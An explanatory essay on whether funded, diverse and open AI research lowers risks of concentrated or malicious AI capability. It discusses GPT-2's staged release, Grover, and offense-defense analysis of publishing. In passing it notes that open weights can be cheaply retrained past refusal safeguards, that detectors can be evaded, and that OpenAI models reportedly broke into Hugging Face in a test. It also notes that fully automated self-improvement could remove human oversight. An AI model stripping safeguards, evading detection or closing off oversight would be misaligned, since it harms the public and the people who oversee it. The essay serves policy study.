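# Whether a well-funded, diverse and open AI research base reduces the risks of concentrated or malicious AI capability

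## The claim, its terms and who does AI research today

An AI research base is the people, institutions, money, computing power and shared results that a society uses to do AI research. Many computer scientists and policymakers believe that a base with generous funding, many independent groups and open results makes advanced AI less dangerous. They argue that it lets defenders learn as fast as attackers and keeps any single company or government from controlling the technology. Critics reply that published knowledge and downloadable models also help attackers, or that research money leaves power with whoever has the computing hardware.

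*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea et al., 2025) is one of the fuller statements of the favourable view. Sixteen researchers wrote it for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. The paper argues that nobody can predict where the next advance in AI will come from, so a government should spread its basic-research money over many approaches. It adds that companies will not do this, because they fund what they can sell and often have more reason to pursue market share than privacy or security. Outsiders also cannot easily check the companies' work, because testing a large model takes access to the kind of platform it runs on, and a company has little incentive to give that access to potential competitors. The paper therefore calls for sustained federal grants and shared public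 computing. Much of its case concerns American competitiveness, with safety as one benefit among several, and CRA's members would probably receive a good part of the money.

"Safety" covers two dangers here. Capability is concentrated when so few companies or governments control advanced AI that others cannot check or resist them. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to harm others, for example through hacking, fraud or weapons development. Worries about concentration centre on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which need vast amounts of compute (processing power) to train and run. A remedy for one danger can worsen the other, because ending a monopoly gives more people access to the technology, including some criminals.

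### Six claims in one

The favourable view is that funding, diversity and openness in AI research each reduce two dangers, concentrated capability and malicious capability. That makes six separate claims, one for each property and danger, and any of them can be false even if the others are true.

Public money can support researchers who have no obligations to the leading AI companies, but it can also strengthen those companies. State guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz. That spending probably made the world market less concentrated by giving American companies rivals, but it also strengthened a group of firms inside China. The form of the funding matters too. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how cloud credits, which are free computing time that a provider gives to universities,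 let researchers use tools they could not otherwise afford but may also steer them towards topics that suit the provider's platform. The article is a narrative review and does not measure how often this happens.

Funding affects malicious use mainly through the research it pays for. Taufer and colleagues list preventing harmful attacks on AI systems among the questions that need long-term public support. This is safety research, meaning work to find, measure or reduce harms from AI systems. But researchers who want to stop an attack often have to work out how to carry it out first. In those cases the grant pays for dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both protection and harm.

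Diversity among AI models does not always reduce concentration, because, as Marciniak observes, competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. Customers then see variety even though one company owns the infrastructure. Chip supply fits this description. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Nvidia chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

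Diversity can increase the risk of malicious use because an attacker can pick the least cautious developer. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open models by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from 2025. The American company Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept the model closed. The Chinese company DeepSeek let anyone download its R1 model, which by July of that year scored higher on general benchmarks. Newer models have since overtaken both. The example was imperfect even then because Anthropic keeps its models closed anyway and general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, as the think tank partly concedes. Still, one laboratory's restraint gives little protection if another releases an equally dangerous system, which becomes more likely as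 the number of laboratories grows.

Both claims about openness depend on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Releasing the weights weakens a monopoly because a small company or a university can use the model without the developer's permission, but the effect is smaller than it seems if the developer withholds the rest. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes ostensibly open models as "open in name only" when firms release code and weights but withhold the training data or the procedures for evaluation. A competitor can run such a model but cannot rebuild it, and has to wait for the developer's next release to get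 a better one.

A criminal may also use the same download. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with the weights can retrain the model at little cost until it complies, and the developer cannot recall the files. How much this matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge allow. A related question, called counterfactual possession, is whether someone would have obtained the knowledge even if nobody had published it. Both affect what security scholars call the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology or a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

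### Degrees of openness

"Open" can describe a conference talk or a program anyone can install. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model to find security flaws in software. It can share this work at six levels, and each gives the recipient something different.

At the lowest level, the laboratory publishes only the idea that a model trained on records of past repairs can find new flaws. Other teams learn that the goal is achievable and roughly how to pursue it, which spares them some failed attempts. If the laboratory also publishes the detailed method, including the model's design, the training steps, the settings and what failed, a skilled team can try to reproduce the result, though it must still write the software, gather the data and pay for the compute. Publishing the code removes much of the engineering work. It also lets readers check whether the program does what the paper describes,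 which is useful because whether a method works often depends on small choices that papers leave out.

Readers who have the training data can check it for errors, bias, planted examples, and test questions that slipped in and inflated the model's scores. If they also have the code and enough compute, they can fully reconstruct the model. Anyone who has the weights can skip that step and the cost of training, run the model on private machines where nobody monitors its use, and adapt it to new purposes. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study in which ordinary users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while retraining it for harmless purposes.

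A finished tool requires the least from its user, who submits a program and receives a list of flaws. A laboratory that keeps the tool on its own servers can monitor its use and block people who abuse it. The laboratory can go further with structured access, which lets chosen users work with a model or dataset under conditions, without receiving a copy. It has no such control over a tool that people download and run themselves.

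The six levels are ordered by how little skill and money the recipient needs, not by how much the recipient learns. A developer can open a high level while closing all those below it. For example, millions of people use chatbots whose methods, data and weights are secret. Data and code are most useful to a scientist who wants to check a company's claims, but a criminal has little use for them and would prefer the weights or the tool. A developer can therefore sometimes publish more for scientists without giving criminals more that they can use, although detailed methods can help both. Licences can also limit how weights are used. Stanford HAI distinguishes open weights with no limits on use from weights with restrictions and weights for noncommercial use only. Such limits bind law-abiding companies but are unlikely to stop criminals.

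### Kinds of diversity

Diversity is just as loose a word. It can refer to institutions, such as universities, companies, government laboratories and nonprofit groups, which differ in what they reward and what they may keep secret. It can refer to methods, which matter because a hundred laboratories that all train the same sort of model may miss the same problems. Taufer and colleagues want money for alternatives to today's dominant designs. It can also refer to funders, which matter because any funder, including a government, can apply pressure. Chesterman and Loy write that the United States has recently shown how research funding can be used as a weapon to enforce ideological compliance in universities. A university that replaces a company's money with a single ministry's is still dependent on its funder.

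AI research has become more varied by country in some respects, while becoming less varied by institution. In Stanford HAI's count, China's share of the year's hundred most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while that of the United States fell from 64 to 46. American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. (The web summary of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 for American organisations and 35 for Chinese ones, and does not explain the difference.) In every country, companies produced almost all of these models.

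### Who builds the models

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent. Five more came from companies and universities together, two from other bodies, and one from academia alone. Chesterman and Loy cite a similar share, 90 percent, for 2024. The underlying list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff choose models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI warns against reading the list as a census.

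Industry's share is also a limited measure of concentration, because dozens of evenly matched competitors could produce nine-tenths of all models. The count by organisation is more informative. Five companies in two countries made 54 of the 95 models: OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. This count gives a small specialised model the same weight as a frontier model, so it probably understates how concentrated frontier development is.

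### Where the researchers go

For years the movement of people pointed the same way. Taufer and colleagues report that the share of AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022, and Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) put it at 70 percent for 2023, amid talk of an academic brain drain. Newer data complicate that story. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. Among those who went to companies, universities or government, the company share fell from a peak of 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024. (If the count includes graduates with other outcomes, such as self-employment or unemployment, the 2024 figure is 63 percent. The older 71 percent for 2022 probably rests on this wider count.)

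Industry's share fell because universities hired more new AI PhDs, from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number going to companies barely changed, from 280 to 288. CRA also tracks computing PhDs of all specialties, including AI, at 63 academic units that have reported each year since 2020. Industry's share of those graduates with known employment fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. If AI graduates followed the wider field, most of the shift towards universities has already reversed. All these figures cover only new graduates, so they miss professors whom companies hire in mid-career.

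### Who publishes

Companies build most of the leading AI models but publish a small share of AI research. According to Stanford HAI, academic institutions produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, government institutions 12.4 percent, companies 11.5 percent and nonprofit organisations 4.6 percent.

Whether companies now publish less is harder to establish. Stanford HAI credits industry with 17 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2021, 19 of those from 2022 and only 6 of those from 2024. The drop may not mean that companies are withdrawing, because papers from 2024 are still gathering citations. Part of it may also reflect joint authorship. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five, but industry as a whole is credited with only six, probably because papers with university co-authors fall into a separate category. None of these figures includes papers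 that companies decide not to publish.

There is much firmer evidence that companies disclose less about the models they sell. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and made the code open source for only four; in 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer state the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index. AI News, citing the AI Index, reports that companies test their models for safety but rarely publish the results on a common set of benchmarks that would let outsiders compare models.

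Meanwhile, uploads to Hugging Face, the main public repository for downloadable models, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, behind access through a developer's own servers. Companies in different countries also differ in how openly they publish their research. Taufer and colleagues quote the Stanford language researcher Chris Manning, who said after DeepSeek's technical papers appeared that "the best way to learn about LLMs is to read papers by Chinese companies."

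## The case that broad and open research protects

Taufer and colleagues argue from the fact that some of the methods behind today's AI began as research with no obvious buyer. Their example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton laid its foundations decades ago, and grants from the US National Science Foundation supported Barto's work. In 2025 the two men received the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the technique, which the paper describes as central to all major AI systems. A funder that backed only products close to market would probably have missed it. However, one success cannot show how often broad funding produces such results, and the paper does not count the grants that produced nothing useful.

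This matters for safety because scientists still do not fully understand some basic things about large models, such as why they improve as they grow, how they reach a particular decision or how to deal with faulty training data. A company has good reason to fix a fault in a product it sells today, but less reason to spend ten years finding out why such faults occur, since its competitors could use the answer too. Taufer and colleagues expect similar neglect of AI for national security and public services.

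Most outsiders could not afford to do this work on their own machines. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and hundreds of thousands of dollars a day running it. Without independent tests, according to the paper, people may never notice which problems researchers failed to study. The paper recommends fully funding two federal programmes that were still at an early stage in 2025. The National AI Research Resource would give researchers across the country computing power and data, and the Department of Energy's FASST programme would support work on science and national security. The funding would have to continue for years, because chips soon become obsolete and are of little use without support staff and training.

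### From research to protection

Research grants protect people indirectly, by supporting those who look for flaws in AI models. If a flaw lets criminals get past the safeguards of a widely used model, someone else has to find it, which is more likely if many people are looking, including some who have no product to defend. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if only a few companies have the expertise to build leading models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.

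The finder then has to share what they learn. Google, for example, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. With these tools, it found possible security problems in open-source software more effectively than with older methods. Repairs to such software help everyone who runs it, including organisations that did none of the research.

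Sharing alone does not protect a town council or a small charity that has nobody who can judge whether a repair applies to its systems. Taufer and colleagues therefore want money for courses, for support staff and for software libraries that help smaller organisations build trustworthy systems, and they want it to reach community colleges as well as research universities. Getting expertise to these organisations is probably the weakest step from research to protection, because most new AI PhDs go to companies and nothing guarantees that any of the rest will work for a town council.

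Some flaws may be impossible to fix because they come from the method itself. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, apply this worry to deep learning, the technique behind nearly all leading AI models, in which layers of artificial neurons learn patterns from large datasets. They cite evidence that such systems can fail in situations unlike their training data, or when malicious users exploit them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if a serious flaw turned out to be inherent, society would need another method that researchers had kept developing. Different methods can also be combined in new designs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with much older search techniques.

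### Why researchers crowd into the leading method

Daron Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, used an economic model to explain why companies tend to do too little to keep those alternatives alive. Samuel Kortum (2012), in his *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, illustrated the idea with electric cars. Before a mass market existed, an inventor who improved them could not earn much at once. The inventor could not expect to earn much later either, because by the time the market grew, somebody else would probably have a better design.

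In Acemoglu's simplest version, technology A is in use and technology B may replace it. A scientist spends a share x of the available time on A and the rest on B. The function h gives the chance of success for a given amount of time, and each extra hour adds less than the one before. Success raises a technology's quality from 1 to 1 + λ. With probability p, B replaces A in the next period. With probability v, somebody else improves on the scientist's invention before then and takes the later income. The scientist's expected income is:

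h(x)(1 + λ)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] + h(1 − x)(1 + λ)p(1 − v)

An improvement to A earns the scientist income immediately, and again later if A is still in use and nobody has overtaken the scientist. An improvement to B earns income only if B takes over and nobody has overtaken the scientist. As v, the chance of being overtaken, approaches 1, the income from B disappears and all the research goes to A. Society still benefits when somebody else builds on the invention, because the follow-up starts from a higher level. The calculation of society's gain therefore uses (1 − v) + v(1 + λ) in both places where the scientist's income uses (1 − v), which makes work on B much more valuable.

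Acemoglu gives no numbers for this version, but the gap can be large even under simple assumptions. Suppose h is the square root of the time spent, each success raises quality by half, and v is 80 percent. If B has a 50 percent chance of taking over, the scientist spends less than 1 percent of their time on it, while the best share for society is about 14 percent. If B is certain to take over, the scientist still spends only about 4 percent of their time on it, while the best share is about 66 percent.

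In Acemoglu's fuller model, which has many scientists and products, the market can settle into doing no research on alternatives, even though moving a few researchers to them would raise long-run growth. This result holds only if technologies replace one another often enough.

Scientists who don't choose their research purely for money reduce the problem. Some are better at unfashionable work, some are more optimistic about it, and some just enjoy it. Acemoglu suggests this may be a reason to have universities and independent laboratories, because a profit-seeking employer would want to move such people back to the leading technology. He calls this diversity of researchers a partial remedy, but warns that research can become too diverse and that economists still need to test the framework against data.

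The history of AI fits Acemoglu's model in one respect. As Klinger and colleagues describe, many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and the 1980s, but the method took off only in the 2010s, when graphics chips designed for video games made it practical. It was ready by then because some researchers had kept working on it while it was unprofitable. But the model concerns economic growth, and a neglected technology could be more dangerous than the leading one, so supporters of broad research need another reason to think that the neglected alternatives include safer ones. One plausible reason is that a company can usually sell a more capable AI system sooner than one that is merely easier to check.

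### Five teams and one blind spot

The benefit of breadth depends on how independent the researchers are. If five teams each have a 20 percent chance of finding a defence against a new kind of attack, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. If all five share the same blind spot, so that they succeed or fail together, the probability is 20 percent, the same as for one team.

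Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose that all five teams get their ideas from the same AI model, and that half the time its suggestions lead them all away from any defence that would work. If each team's overall chance of success is still 20 percent, its chance must be 40 percent when the model doesn't mislead it. At least one of the five teams then succeeds 46 percent of the time. Adding five more teams that use the same model raises this to just under 50 percent, and no number of teams can raise it above 50. With ten independent teams, the figure would be 89 percent. Once researchers share a large blind spot, funding a different approach helps more than funding another team.

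Narayanan raised this possibility in a September 2026 note on AI-led research at Anthropic. He wrote that ideas become alike over time when everyone uses the same or similar models, though he thought it too early to tell whether this would hurt the companies involved. Shared data can also make research more alike. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms from AI, relies on news reports. Teams that all work from it will miss the same attacks if no journalist heard about them. A single funder can make research more uniform without giving orders, if its reviewers favour one approach and applicants learn to propose it. A university, a start-up and a government laboratory may therefore look diverse while depending on the same model, dataset and grant programme.

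The example also assumes that society can afford five teams. If the five have to share one team's budget and each team's chance drops to 4 percent, together they do slightly worse than the single team did. This is a serious concern for research that involves training a frontier model, but much less so for a defence that a few people can develop on an ordinary server.

### Resilience over restriction

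If it takes many people to find defences, limiting who may have advanced AI makes that harder. This is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation, their word for policies that limit who has powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm.

They doubt that nonproliferation can work, because the methods for building capable models are already widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals would ignore the licences. They also think it would make some failures worse. If many applications depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. And a country that had relied on keeping models secret would have few other defences if the weights leaked.

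Resilience means placing defences at the points where attacks arrive. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user wants it for marketing or for phishing, a fraud that tricks people into revealing passwords. An email filter, a browser warning or a trained employee can stop the phishing message whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because an organisation can search its own systems for weaknesses and repair them before attackers find them.

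They want governments to fund research on AI risks, build early-warning systems, hire more technical staff, protect whistleblowers and encourage software developers to use AI for defence. They consider these measures worthwhile however AI develops. They are more cautious about competition and open models, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting both for now, provided that governments are ready to change course.

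A year later they defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. By their account, he concluded that it is not, because even its developers cannot foresee some of its risks, and that this justifies extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from selling some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting models can gain only that much time. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because these require enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck in AI. That claim goes too far, since training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips from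 very few suppliers. Their point is much stronger for models whose weights are already public.

The best historical evidence for openness comes from software security. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Their use became mainly defensive, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. But a fuzzer only points to a flaw, whereas OpenAI's models broke into the model repository Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that the incident is a reason for more openness because companies that give their strongest models only to approved organisations cannot know whom attackers will target next.

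Narayanan and Kapoor expect a difficult transition, with real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. In their view, governments have neglected resilience because it takes laws, budgets and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive can impose a restriction alone. That explanation is a problem for their own proposal, because if governments do not organise the defences in time, powerful models will reach attackers before hospitals are ready.

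### Which funding speeds up dangerous capability

The argument that five teams are more likely to succeed than one also applies to attackers trying to break into a system, and a broad research programme may help them by making AI more powerful or cheaper. The risk is greater if, as the case for broad research assumes, nobody can predict the next breakthrough, because then nobody can be sure it will be safe.

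The effect of funding on risk depends largely on which research it supports. Grants for more capable general models speed up dangerous capability most directly, though the effect may be small where companies already spend far more on the same work. Grants for neglected approaches are harder to judge, because they may determine whether anyone pursues the work at all. Taufer and colleagues want research on learning from limited data and on energy-efficient designs. Success in either could make capable models much cheaper to build, which would help both universities and attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could cause instability if governments had relied on nonproliferation and neglected resilience.

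Other grants give attackers very little, such as those for repairing hospital software, training security staff for local governments, or studying how criminals actually use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find a "striking dearth of knowledge" on that last subject. Research on how models reach decisions, or on how well their safeguards work, is harder to classify. It helps developers correct a model, but a better understanding of models can also make them more capable, and a published test of safeguards may show people how to get around them. A public computing centre can support any of this work, so its effect depends on which projects it accepts.

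Narayanan has more recently made an exception for AI that improves itself. In his July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the normal-technology view holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. His September note adds that people need enough points at which they can oversee the process, and that a fully closed loop could remove those points. He thinks regulating such a loop is arguably better than setting limits based on compute. On this view, funding the complete automation of AI research would be dangerous even if many independent groups shared the money and published their results.

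## The case that published research helps attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience depends on defenders gaining at least as much from shared knowledge as attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that this holds for AI. They argued that AI researchers had taken the idea from computer security, where it is often true, without checking whether it applied to their own field. Their main example was a dispute over the language model GPT-2.

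### The GPT-2 dispute

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often continue for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing, so it withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights, and released a much smaller version. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a program's maker about a flaw first and the public later, once a fix is ready.

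OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted few of them to do so at first, so that the field had time to discuss the consequences. Over the next nine months it released increasingly large versions, a policy known as staged release, and gave selected partners early access to the biggest ones. The analogy with software was loose, because a software maker can fix a flaw during the delay, whereas nobody could issue a fix for the public's habit of trusting fluent text.

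OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built their own full-size version of GPT-2 and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to copy. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking several. To train their copy, the students had to assemble a substitute for OpenAI's unpublished data. Their attempt to get round a restriction therefore also produced a lasting public resource, with close to 500,000 downloads a month according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

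A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed both to write fake news and to detect it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) started from threat modelling, in which security specialists study a system from the attacker's point of view before designing protection. Grover told its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy, and it flagged GPT-2's articles with 96 percent accuracy without having trained on any. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers wrote that the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist could afford to build a bigger one. He thought existing generators were too hard to steer to do much damage yet. The team published the smaller models, gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied for it, and opened it to everyone some months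 later.

Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued for releasing such models on two opposite grounds. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying the models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he wrote that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

OpenAI also had defenders. Some people had pointed out that programs such as Photoshop already made fake media possible. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

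OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* ended the experiment nine months after it began. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so releasing it seemed to add little. A terrorism research centre had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone, and publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Both sides could cite that lack of evidence, since the delay may have worked or the model may never have been very dangerous.

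### When secrecy works

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted two clichés about whether secrecy improves security. Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his theory, which classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they improve the defence. Each effect can be high or low, which gives four cases. Disclosing open-source software helps defenders a lot and attackers little, and the reverse is true of military secrets. If disclosure would help both sides a lot, the defenders should share the information among themselves, and if it would help neither much, the information may as well be public.

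How much published research helps an attacker depends largely on how many attempts the attacker gets. An army may suffer heavy losses learning where a minefield is, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall repeatedly with little effort or risk and soon find out whatever its owner was hiding. Swire used the letter L for how much an attacker learns from each attack, but he ranked his factors only as high or low, without numbers, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) observed.

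Applied to AI, this suggests that some secrets last longer than others. Somebody who uses a model on its developer's servers can find weak spots in its safeguards by trial and error, but cannot easily recover its weights that way. Secrecy may also have a commercial motive, which Swire discussed in a later paper outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. A company may keep something secret for safety, to protect it from competitors, or both, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

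### Five factors

Shevlane and Dafoe extended Swire's approach from the details of a defence to scientific knowledge in general. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories. So a paper can fail their test and still be worth publishing.

The effect of publication depends on what attackers and defenders would have known without it. Publication changes little for attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another research group would soon have published the same result, because every group could say that. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. A published warning is valuable to defenders if a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant if there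 is only one obvious way to misuse it.

To apply published research, people must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which could be an afternoon's programming or a large laboratory. Attackers can sometimes use defensive knowledge too, for example by studying a detector's design to learn what to avoid.

The other factors concern only defence. Publication may bring more people and money to the search for a solution, but this achieves little if no good solution exists. A superficial change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how a system works. Some attacks are easy to detect, while others are powerful enough to overwhelm any protection. A solution also has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but someone has to replace each vulnerable lock in person.

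### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people of moderate ability, because the least capable cannot use the knowledge and the most capable would have found it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the Goldilocks zone.

Published research can help attackers who are able to use it but could not have produced it themselves. This group includes nearly every other expert when only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, and it extends to people with hardly any skill when an attack comes as a ready-made program. A single AI publication can help several such groups, because its ideas, code and weights each suit people with different skills and budgets.

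The zone explains why Shevlane and Dafoe were unsatisfied by Zellers's point about serious propagandists. A government may well be able to build its own text generator, but a small gang of fraudsters probably cannot. But other criminals may do the gang's technical work for it. Underground markets now sell packaged AI tools that reduce the skill needed for an attack, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

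### Software, viruses, keys and bombs

Publishing a software flaw after warning the maker tends to help defenders, because software does well on most of these factors. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers could often have found the flaw anyway.

Publishing research is riskier in other fields because defenders gain less from it. Some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine, so research on making pathogens may never lead to protection. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although he had followed the customs of his own profession.

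Nuclear engineering is the extreme case of research that helps attackers more than defenders. If scientists had published their work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have found it easier to build weapons that could destroy each other's cities, but the research would not have helped anyone build better shelters. Shevlane and Dafoe qualify this by noting that a country with nuclear weapons may deter others from attacking it.

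### An illustration in numbers

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula. The following calculation is an illustration with invented inputs, which shows how their factors combine:

harm added = (1 − chance attackers get the knowledge anyway) × chance they can use it

harm averted = (1 − chance defenders get it anyway) × chance a fix exists × share of targets that adopt it

| | Software flaw | Voice imitation |
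|---|---|---|
| Attackers get the knowledge anyway | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Attackers can use it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defenders get it anyway | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A fix exists | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Targets adopt the fix | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **Harm added** | **0.15** | **0.35** |
| **Harm averted** | **0.58** | **0.06** |

Publishing the software flaw prevents almost four times as much harm as it adds, but publishing the voice-imitation method adds almost six times as much harm as it prevents.

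In the software case, publication would still do more good than harm if every attacker could use the flaw, because the added harm would only double to 0.30. The result is more sensitive to whether targets install the repair. If fewer than about 21 percent did, publication would do more harm than good, which could plausibly happen with cheap cameras or old hospital equipment that nobody updates. The result would also reverse if the chance of a fix fell below 23 percent, or if defenders had a better than 79 percent chance of learning about the flaw anyway.

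For voice imitation, no single improvement on the defenders' side is enough to make publication beneficial. Even if every target adopted the fix, the harm averted would rise only to 0.20. Publication would be beneficial if the fix were nearly certain to exist and nearly every target adopted it. It would also be beneficial if attackers had a better than 88 percent chance of getting the method anyway, but then it would add and avert very little harm.

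The formula can overstate the benefit of publication because it includes prevented attacks that might never have happened if nobody had published. In a stricter version, a fix counts as useful only when an attacker has the knowledge and can use it. With the same inputs, and assuming that everyone learns what is published, disclosure cuts the expected harm from the software flaw from 0.30 to 0.14 and raises the expected harm from voice imitation from 0.14 to 0.43. The verdicts stay the same, but the adoption rate required for the software repair rises from 21 to 39 percent. Neither version accounts for timing, although an attacker may strike between the announcement and the repair.

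### Are social weaknesses harder to repair?

The low figures for voice imitation reflect Shevlane and Dafoe's main claim about AI. Because AI automates things that only people used to do, it can stand in for a person wherever people deal with one another. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Such fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Warning the public to distrust what it reads may also lead people to stop believing true reports.

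Automatic detection solves less of this than its supporters hoped. When the Grover team discarded every article that its detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest, unless it had many such articles to train on. An attacker who has the detector can filter articles in the same way. Using a detector for fake voices would also require somebody to monitor telephone calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about ordinary conversations.

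Evidence on persuasion partly supports Shevlane and Dafoe. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an assessment by a large international group of experts, AI-written text was as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and influence operations had begun to use it, though not yet widely. The ability that OpenAI worried about in 2019 therefore exists, and society has found no general fix. But if widespread use lags behind ability, writing was probably not the main obstacle for propagandists, who also need people to pay attention to them. In the illustration, that would lower the chance that attackers can use the knowledge.

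Some voice frauds have been very large. In one, criminals cloned an executive's voice and stole $35 million from a Japanese firm. Such cases show that the attack works, but they cannot establish how often it happens or how much of the loss depends on published research. Systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are is also scarce more widely, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary.

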